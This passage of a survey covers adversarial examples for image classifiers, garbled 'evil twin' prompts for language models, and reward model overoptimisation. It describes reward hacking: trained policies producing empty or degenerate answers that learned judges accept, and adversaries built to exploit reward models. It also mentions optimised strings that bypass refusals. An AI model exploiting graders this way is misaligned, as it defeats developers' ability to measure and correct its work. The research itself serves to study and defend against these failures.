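
The result for untargeted classifiers is better for judging how closely the categories match, because the design doesn't fix its value. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the original four classifiers on images made from pairs of the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of what the optimiser had found was evidently specific to the classifiers it targeted. The comparison with people is also fairer, since the optimiser hadn't targeted the participants either.

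Even so, 67.3% does not estimate agreement on ordinary photographs, because the images come from a mixture of two categories and were already known to cause mistakes. Whenever people had a clear answer for an image, at least one robust classifier had got it wrong, and other robust classifiers may share some of those mistakes. Participants also had to choose one of two labels, such as lion or frog, even if they thought the picture showed neither. But they faced the same images and the same choice as the classifiers, and still agreed with each other 14 percentage points more often.

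Among the 17 further classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. Robust training controls a classifier's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs, and these images were not restricted to that distance. That may be why the perceptual manifolds of robust networks can still have far more dimensions than photographs do. However, all 17 classifiers were robust, and Reznik and colleagues included no ordinary classifiers for comparison. Their experiment therefore shows that a gap remains after adversarial training, but it cannot show whether the training narrows that gap. The CIFAR-10 results of Golan and colleagues suggest that adversarial training does narrow it.

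### Generative classifiers

Whereas an ordinary classifier learns only to separate categories, a generative classifier learns how probable an image $x$ is for each category $c$, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'}p(x\mid c')\,p(c')}$$

In principle, such a model can also identify images that are improbable for every category. Reznik and colleagues suggest it as a possible remedy because its training gives it information about regions that robust training does not cover.

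Golan's experiments offer some support. The digit classifier that best predicted people's ratings was generative. The best CIFAR-10 classifier was a hybrid, trained both to label images and to give real images a high probability. It had the same design as one of the ordinary classifiers, so its advantage over that classifier came from how it was trained and used. But on the controversial images alone, it was not significantly better than the adversarially trained classifiers, and on ordinary photographs, a conventional classifier predicted people's ratings best.

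More recent work uses text-to-image models, which can classify an image by comparing how well different captions account for it. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested three of these models on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, Imagen chose the shape 99% of the time, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, compared with an average of 96% for people. According to Reznik and colleagues, these classifiers also came close to human accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image and made errors similar to people's.

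It is unclear how much of this comes from generative training itself, because the models also differ from conventional classifiers in size and training data. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) isolates the effect by varying the weight on the generative part of training in a series of hybrid models. Its results suggest that generative training helps, but that more of it is not always better. Shape bias rose with the weight, to nearly 70% in the best hybrids. On distorted images, however, hybrids made more human-like errors than models at either extreme, although Imagen's errors were more human-like still.

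Golan and colleagues also warn that generative models often assign a high probability to images that match real ones only in simple properties such as average colour or contrast. An optimiser might exploit that weakness much as it exploits a conventional classifier. Reznik's search needs only a model's output scores, so researchers could use it to test generative classifiers on ImageNet categories. Reznik and colleagues say this comparison has yet to be done.

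## Language models and text that people cannot read

Text needs a different standard from images for what counts as a small change. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Vicuna, an open model used in several experiments below, has a list of 32,000. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255, but no token is partway between "cat" and "dog". Any edit to a text adds, removes or replaces something a reader can see.

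The same word can often be split into tokens in several ways, and changing the split does not change the text a person sees. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that random splits lowered scores on a multilingual maths test by 21% for a model with 4 billion weights and by 16% for one with 14 billion. However, someone who only types a question cannot control how the software splits it.

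Researchers therefore usually require an altered text to keep the original's meaning, rather than to stay within a set distance of it (a perturbation budget). Meaning is closer to what people care about, but no formula defines when two texts mean the same thing, so somebody has to judge each case. Other researchers don't require the text to be readable, and look for strings that seem meaningless but affect a model as a meaningful sentence would.

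### Same meaning, different answer

Early attacks made small edits by rule. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) describes one method that applied fixed substitutions, such as replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun, and another that found the most influential words in a text and swapped them for synonyms. To check that the meaning survived, the second method used automatic similarity scores, which later work found unreliable. Synonym swaps also tend to produce awkward sentences. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), fluent rewordings written by language models misled other models more often than word-by-word swaps did.

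In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to replace words with synonyms throughout three standard tests, then gave the original and altered versions to 23 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points, while rearranging the sentences without changing the words lowered it by only 1.64 points. With synonyms, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 70.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 84.9% to 76.1%. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on particular words than on abstract linguistic knowledge.

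Their own example casts some doubt on this. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". Only the original phrase is the name of the theory, so a student who knew the theory might hesitate too. The rewriting also seems to have spoiled some questions for everyone. All eleven models that scored above 75% on the original test lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points, although they came from different developers and varied greatly in size. On a clinical test with free-form answers, where no option has to match a technical term, 19 of the 23 models lost less than 2 points out of 50. Testing people on the altered questions would show how much of the loss is specific to the models.

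In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to robust accuracy. They generated about 20 rewordings of each test problem and counted a problem as solved only if a model answered the original and every rewording correctly. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 94.8% of a set of primary-school maths problems in their original wording but only 38.0% by the stricter count. The rewordings included polite phrasings, versions addressed to an artist or a chef, and versions that broke the problem into a series of questions. The kinds of rewording that lowered accuracy most were largely the same across models, much as image classifiers share weaknesses.

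A failure rate of about 4.5% per rewording would be enough to produce the fall from 94.8% to 38.0%, given 20 rewordings and independent errors. Some of those failures could occur because the rewording changed the right answer, and the calculation would be the same. Thakur and colleagues used another language model to discard faulty rewordings and did not compare its decisions with people's. When they changed the models that wrote, checked and marked the material, the average loss across all models and tests fell from 45.9 points to as little as 34.0.

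A single rewording usually has little effect on a strong model. *Magenta* (2026) describes a test with paraphrased problems from AIME 2026, a hard mathematics competition for school students. The score of a model with 375 billion weights fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a loss of one problem out of 30, and a model with 7 billion weights lost three problems. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable change in the choices of four recent models across 262 reworded prompts about what to protect, such as a painting or a dog out in the rain. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), stronger models made fewer mistakes on one paraphrase, but still failed noticeably often when they had to withstand several from a system trained to find damaging ones. As with images, ordinary variation rarely causes failures, but searching makes them much easier to find.

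### Larger models

If these failures came from crude concepts that improve with scale, larger models should be harder to mislead. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as whether a film review is positive or an email is spam. The attacks kept the original text and added a short string of tokens, usually at the end, that a person would ignore as junk.

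Larger models were harder to fool on only some tasks. On film reviews, the strongest attack fooled the smallest model nearly every time but fooled a model with 12 billion weights less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words was longer.

Adversarial training worked on models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. Larger models also resisted the attack better when the junk string appeared slightly earlier in the text than in training, but no model resisted it reliably when the string came at the beginning. The models seem to have learned something narrower than "ignore the junk", since a person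 who had learned to ignore junk at the end of an email would presumably ignore it at the start too.

At every model size, doubling the computation used for an attack helped the attacker more than doubling the computation used for adversarial training helped the defender. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually reverse. The effect of model size also depends on the type of edit. In *FLUKE* (2025), misspellings in maths problems changed the results of Llama 3.1 in 10% of cases for the version with 8 billion weights and 2% for the version with 405 billion. Edits involving negation changed the results in 22% and 18% of cases, respectively.

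### Evil twins

The junk strings in these attacks only have to push a model towards a wrong label. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for strings that could replace an entire request. They took an ordinary prompt $p^*$, such as "Describe the star formation process", and had Vicuna write 100 responses to it. They then searched for a different prompt $p$ that would make the same responses as likely as possible. This amounts to minimising

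$$d(p^*\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\big[\log P(r\mid p^*)-\log P(r\mid p)\big]$$

where $P(r\mid p)$ is the probability that the model gives response $r$ to prompt $p$. The distance is zero if the model treats the two prompts identically.

The search uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would help at each position, tries a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. It cannot take small steps along the gradient because tokens are discrete. For the prompt about stars, the search ended with a string that includes "Produ", "of stars" and "efect" among fragments of other words. This string was at a distance of 4.4 from the original. For comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the 100 responses and asked what prompt could have produced them. GPT-4's suggestion, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", was at a distance of 16.3.

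Across 100 prompts, the garbled string was closer to the original than GPT-4's suggestion 92% of the time. But GPT-4 had to guess the original request without seeing it, and it sometimes guessed a different one. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", it suggested asking how to aerate the soil in one's garden, which omits the "two". The comparison therefore does not show that garbled text works better than a faithful paraphrase.

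The strings also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 strings to various models and had GPT-4 score how well each answer fitted the original request. Vicuna, the model they had made the strings for, got the top score on 71, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36.

### Unnatural languages

An answer on the right topic is weak evidence that a model has understood a string. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a harder test in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They started from a sentence, shuffled its words, inserted exclamation marks, and then replaced tokens one at a time. At every step they kept the version from which two small models were most likely to recover the original sentence when asked to translate it. The results mix words from the original with scraps of code, punctuation and German.

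They then asked ordinary questions about the garbled text. One set of texts stated facts about invented companies and people, so a model could not answer from memory. The other set was 100 easy maths problems, which require a model to work out how the numbers relate to one another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five models that were not used in the search.

| Model | Facts, original | Facts, shuffled | Facts, garbled | Maths, original | Maths, shuffled | Maths, garbled |
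|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |

"Shuffled" is the text the search started from, which has all the original words in random order with exclamation marks added. Every model did better on the garbled text than on the shuffled text, so the search added something useful or at least found a more helpful order.

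Duan and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the one with mislabelled photographs. They trained three models on 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, after garbling the instructions but not the answers. When the models answered ordinary instructions, a judge preferred their answers to those of conventionally trained models about half the time, as it would if there were no difference. The models had already learned English and the answers were still readable, which makes this result less surprising. On a separate collection of tests, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored 55.7% after training on the original instructions, 54.7% with garbled ones and 51.6% with none. The larger Llama gives better evidence, scoring 76.0%, 74.8% and 63.1%.

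### Leftover meaning

The obvious alternative explanation is that the strings are badly damaged English and the models piece together what is left. This is likely, because Duan and colleagues start their search from the words of the original sentence, and the most successful version of Melamed's search starts from a readable suggestion by GPT-4. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably retain original words, and that excluding those words made the results much worse. Many of the other fragments have more meaning than they appear to. The string for aerating soil contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". Neither team asked people to answer from the strings, and a patient reader might do quite well on this one.

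In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) built ten-token prompts of this kind that made a model continue with exactly the same words as it had after an ordinary passage. In the model they studied most closely, they could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation. They then replaced each remaining token with 10,000 alternatives in turn. Some tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was almost impossible to replace, and it usually led into the continuation as naturally as in ordinary text.

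The keywords even kept their usual meanings. One garbled prompt contained "Phoenix" and led the model to write about the largest city in Arizona. When Rakotonirina and colleagues changed the word to "Toronto", the model wrote about the largest city in Canada. They also found that, on average, they could delete 61% of the tokens from a natural passage and get the same continuation. Since the model can continue a passage from so little of its text, it can be expected to respond to garbled prompts that contain some meaningful words.

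Some evidence points the other way. Melamed and colleagues had tested the same explanation by replacing single tokens with a marker for an unknown word. This generally disrupted the garbled prompts more than the ordinary ones, which means that few of the garbled prompts' tokens were unnecessary. The marker is an unusual input, which may be why Rakotonirina and colleagues found more harmless replacements when they tried thousands of ordinary tokens. But they also found that shuffling the tokens destroyed the effect, even when the last token stayed in place, so the strings are not just lists of keywords. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that a small part of a model's internal activity clearly distinguishes such prompts from natural ones, so the model may process the two differently even when it produces the same output.

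Duan's title alludes to the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples are features, but the parallel is loose. Like non-robust features, the keywords occur in ordinary data and are predictive, but people can read them and use them in the same way. The odd combinations of tokens around them are unfamiliar to people, but Rakotonirina and colleagues found that most adjacent pairs never occur in the model's training text, so the model cannot have learned those pairs as useful patterns there. A closer match is the patterned "starfish" image that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, which has the right colours but shows no starfish. In both cases the model responds to a few real cues without the arrangement that a person would require.

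On the maths problems, GPT-4o scored 28 percentage points higher with garbled text than with shuffled words. The words left intact in the garbled text cannot fully explain this gap, since the shuffled version contains them all. Duan and colleagues also trained models on garbled maths problems, and these models solved 31.8% of new garbled problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on the original wording. The strings may contain regularities that models can use but people cannot, or training may simply have made the models better at finding numbers in noise.

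### Readable prompts with unexpected effects

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for prompts that people can read but that have nothing to do with the task. They banned words related to the subject, so a prompt for maths problems could not mention numbers or calculation. A language model wrote candidates about personas, rituals or styles of speech, and the search kept and varied those that most improved another model's accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven tests with the best prompts, compared with 59.8% when asked to think step by step. Other prompts made models choose the first option or give even numbers as answers, often more reliably than a direct instruction did.

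Leftover task words cannot explain this, because the filter removed them. But some prompts still contained a hint of the intended effect. The researchers used prompts on themes of primacy to make models pick the first option, and prompts on themes of misdirection to make them answer wrongly. Some prompts may have raised accuracy by changing the length or format of the model's answers, since with the step-by-step request it solved only 83% of the primary-school maths problems, which is low for a model of its size. The effects were also specific to one model and one test, unlike those of the evil twins, so they look more like quirks of a single network than shared patterns.

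Optimised strings can also make a model comply with requests that its developers trained it to refuse.

### Agreement on ordinary categories

Language models that fail in these ways can still agree a good deal with people about everyday concepts. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with the results of classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people judged 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They used a standard algorithm, k-means, to group the words by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside each model. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' groups scored about 0.55 against the human categories, using the best layer of each model. BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, so larger models did not necessarily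 match the human categories better.

Agreement was much weaker within categories. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close each one's embedding was to that of its category name, and compared the ranking with people's ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2.

They also argue that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score any grouping $C$ of the items $X$ by

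$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\frac{\beta}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\|e_i-\bar e_c\|^2$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the information that an item's group gives about which item it is, $e_i$ is the item's embedding, $\bar e_c$ is the average embedding in its group, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The models' groups scored lower, and so better, than the human categories. But k-means chooses groups precisely to make the second term small, while people formed their categories without reference to any model's embeddings. The human categories could hardly have won.

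The low correlation for typicality may also be due more to the use of embeddings than to what models have learned. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), researchers asked models directly how likely a member of a category is to have some feature, and individual models' answers correlated with people's at between 0.38 and 0.85. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models named members of categories, and 92% of their answers were ones that people also give, but the models' answers were far more uniform than people's. For a type of tree, 95% of models answered "oak", which was the first answer of only 31% of people. Agreement about events is lower. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compared people's and models' judgements of which events are typical, and only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 on both measures, where 1 is perfect agreement.

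None of these comparisons involved a search for disagreement, and such a search can change the results for text as it did for images. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) applied the idea of controversial stimuli to sentences. A program replaced words in natural sentences until two models made opposite predictions about which of two sentences people would choose. On these pairs, the models differed more in how well they predicted people's choices, and the weakest did far worse than chance.

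## Optimising against learned reward models and judges

To find sentences on which language models disagree, researchers had to write a program that looks for them. Training can carry out a similar search without anyone intending it. Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a second model, which they have trained to imitate human judgements. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. If the second model gives high scores to some bad responses, training may teach the first model to write them. (The argument about learned human values extends this worry to far stronger optimisers.)

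### From comparisons to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, which gives a single number $R(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe the usual training loss:

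$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that people preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people prefer the first response. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when the first scores 2 points higher.

Developers then adjust the language model $\pi$ to maximise

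$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model they started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from it. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the responses the trained model now writes, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. If they have all become ten times as likely, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. (Melamed and colleagues used the same measure to compare garbled prompts with ordinary ones.) The penalty is there because a reward model learns from a limited range of responses and may be unreliable outside it.

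Optimising against a learned reward model or judge, like attacking a classifier, means holding one model fixed and searching for inputs that raise its score. It is more like evolving fooling images, as Nguyen and colleagues did, than making small changes to a photograph, because the search does not have to stay close to any particular text. Unlike an attacker, who wants the model to make a mistake, a developer hopes that high-scoring answers are good, so a rising score is no evidence of failure. To find out whether the optimisation has failed, someone has to check the same responses against what people want.

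### A model in place of people

That check requires many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the rest.

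Gao and colleagues optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation.

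They found that simple formulas fit the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the formulas for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning are

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d)$$

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

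For best-of-$n$, the divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, so that the true reward is $d(1-0.2d)$. These values are only for illustration.

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
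| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

In this example, the true reward peaks at $d$ = 2.5 and all the gain is gone at $d$ = 5. Choosing the best of 10 responses provides 72% of the largest possible gain, and at 60,000 samples the true reward is only 7% below its peak. Reaching $d$ = 5 would take about 200 billion samples, far more than anyone would draw in practice, so over-optimisation does fairly little harm with this kind of selection.

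Reinforcement learning can go much further. Under the second formula, the gain falls to zero when $d$ is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever the constants. Gao and colleagues found that without a drift penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula held that far, training for 2.7 times the optimal number of steps would erase the entire gain.

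### Noise and misunderstanding

A proxy's score can overstate quality for a reason that has nothing to do with concepts. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward $X$ plus independent random noise $Z$, and that both follow bell curves with a mean of zero. Among responses with a proxy score of $\hat{x}$, the average true reward is

$$\hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

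If the noise varies as much as the true reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of true reward on average. The true reward still rises with the proxy, so this kind of noise can explain disappointing gains but not why the true reward eventually falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. This is the same kind of mistake as classifying an image as a starfish because it is orange and blue. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. Increasing the optimised language model from 1.2 to 6 billion weights hardly changed the divergence at which the true reward peaked.

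In one of the experiment's examples, the prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy's score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model evidently makes errors too. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from another learned model, and its departure from human judgement could be larger or smaller.

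### How much optimisation the data support

More comparisons make a proxy safer to optimise against, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

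where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further drift cannot add anything and may do harm. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A hundred times as many comparisons would add only about 4.6 to it. In best-of-$n$ sampling, that corresponds to a hundred times as many samples.

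They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion weights, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The close fit is a little surprising because the proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent. If that were strictly true, judging one response would reveal nothing about any other, and a reward model would be useless.

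Some methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score.

### Errors that need no optimiser

Reward models also make mistakes on text that nobody has optimised. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) started with a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. They altered the texts in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors or putting spaces around punctuation marks. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, and under some alterations they did worse than guessing.

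The most revealing alteration used an accidental pattern in the test's mathematics questions, where every correct response put the final answer in a box and every incorrect one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as little as 73%. Some of the models' apparent skill at recognising correct mathematics came from scoring boxed answers higher. A few of the other alterations were less fair. One added code comments that called the correct program bad and the incorrect one good, which might also mislead a person in a hurry.

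Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with an extra penalty for giving different scores to a response and its paraphrase. On ordinary conversations, the alterations now lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points, down from 15.3, even though paraphrases were the only alteration used in training. Accuracy on the unaltered texts fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. Adversarially trained image classifiers show a similar trade-off.

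Developers also use ordinary language models as judges. The judge takes a question, a reference answer and a response, and outputs whether the response is correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in such judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was writing fewer than 30 tokens per response, typically a stock phrase that introduces a solution without giving one. The judge, a model with 72 billion weights, kept marking these responses as correct.

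They then tested ten such empty responses, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. On one set of questions from many subjects, the 72-billion-weight judge accepted them 51.4% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4%, OpenAI's o1 0.9% and Claude 4 0.7%. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than medium-sized ones. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help.

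No human marker would accept a punctuation mark as the solution to a problem, so these are clear cases of a judge and a person classifying the same input differently. But the judges' concept of a correct answer may be less strange than the errors suggest, because their training probably included few responses with no answer at all. When Zhao and colleagues trained judges on 20,000 additional examples of openings with no solution, the error rate fell to nearly zero, even for empty responses that were not among the examples. One of these judges still agreed closely with people about ordinary responses, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adversarial training on images has never worked so well, perhaps because an empty response is much easier to describe than everything that can mislead an image classifier.

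### Which flaws training finds

A judge can have many such flaws that training never exploits, because in reinforcement learning the judge can only reward a flawed response if the language model writes one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore propose that what matters is exposure, which is how often the language model produces a type of empty response multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

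Lyu and colleagues studied 14 types of empty response, seven judges and a language model with 1.5 billion weights. Without planted examples, the model produced these types in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and training for 300 steps did not lead to exploitation. The researchers then planted the responses in the model's earlier training data, varying the number of examples of each type. Of the 33 main runs with planted responses, 12 ended in exploitation. The first type exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but it was the type the judge accepted most often in only 6.

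Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method has the model write eight answers to each problem, then compares every answer's reward with the average for the eight and divides by their standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, each accepted answer gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets a weight of 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each accepted answer if the judge accepts six. An empty response that earns the only reward in its group therefore strongly influences training, and this happens most often when the model cannot solve the problem honestly.

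A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge was also much more likely to accept empty responses, which the accuracy test did not include.

These results come from a small model and short runs, and nearly all the exploitation depended on responses that the researchers had planted. They also predict only the first flaw that training exploits, and in several runs a type of flaw that the judge accepted more readily later replaced it. But they show a real difference between reinforcement learning and gradient-based attacks, which can find inputs that no language model would write.

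### Three ways of searching

Bukharin and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a search designed to find failures. For the designed search, they trained a language model as an adversary and rewarded it for responses that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. The adversary's reward in such cases was

$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)$$

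where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's, and $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. The heavy weight on the second score matters. With equal weights, success in one experiment fell from 93% to 16%, probably because the adversary could then do well with responses that both models liked and merely scored differently.

For comparison, they swapped words for synonyms and ran ordinary reinforcement learning for three times the training time that gave the best results. The table shows how often each method produced a response that the target preferred to an ordinary one but human annotators preferred the ordinary one.

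| Target reward model | Synonym swaps | Prolonged ordinary training | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The adversary found a different weakness in each target. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, one to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and one to texts without punctuation. Prolonged ordinary training mostly produced good responses with small faults, such as too much formatting. These faults are milder than Gao's formula would suggest for a run of this length, perhaps because the standard objective penalises drift and Gao's main runs did not.

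The attacks hardly transferred between reward models, unlike most attacks on image classifiers. Reward models may still share many weaknesses. The adversary looked for responses on which two models disagreed, so it passed over any mistake that both made. Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks on image classifiers had the same bias by design.

A third method searches over text directly, token by token, whether or not any language model would write it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, did this with a reward model of 7 billion weights, using a gradient to suggest replacement tokens much as in the search for evil twins. After 1,000 rounds, their best sequence scored 2.24, while responses from an ordinary language model averaged 0.33. That language model had roughly a 1 in $10^{582}$ chance of writing the sequence, so neither sampling nor ordinary training would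 ever have found it.

Directed search therefore finds adversarial inputs soonest. Training the adversary took about 12 hours on 16 processors, the same as an ordinary training run, and made most of its responses adversarial instead of about a fifth. Ordinary reinforcement learning comes next. Selecting the best of $n$ samples (best-of-$n$) is slowest, because each additional unit of KL divergence takes about 2.7 times as many samples. This order comes from separate experiments, as nobody ran all three methods against the same reward model. It also depends on the measure used, since Gao and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ peaked and declined at a lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning. However, much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that do not affect the score, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

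Adversarial training helped here too. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the adversary's responses to the training data, labelled as worse than ordinary ones, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked, and language models could train against the new reward model for two to three times as long before their quality declined. The best quality they reached improved only slightly.

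### When the drift penalty fails

The penalty for drift is meant to keep the language model close to responses that the reward model can score accurately. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had little more effect than stopping training early. For a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

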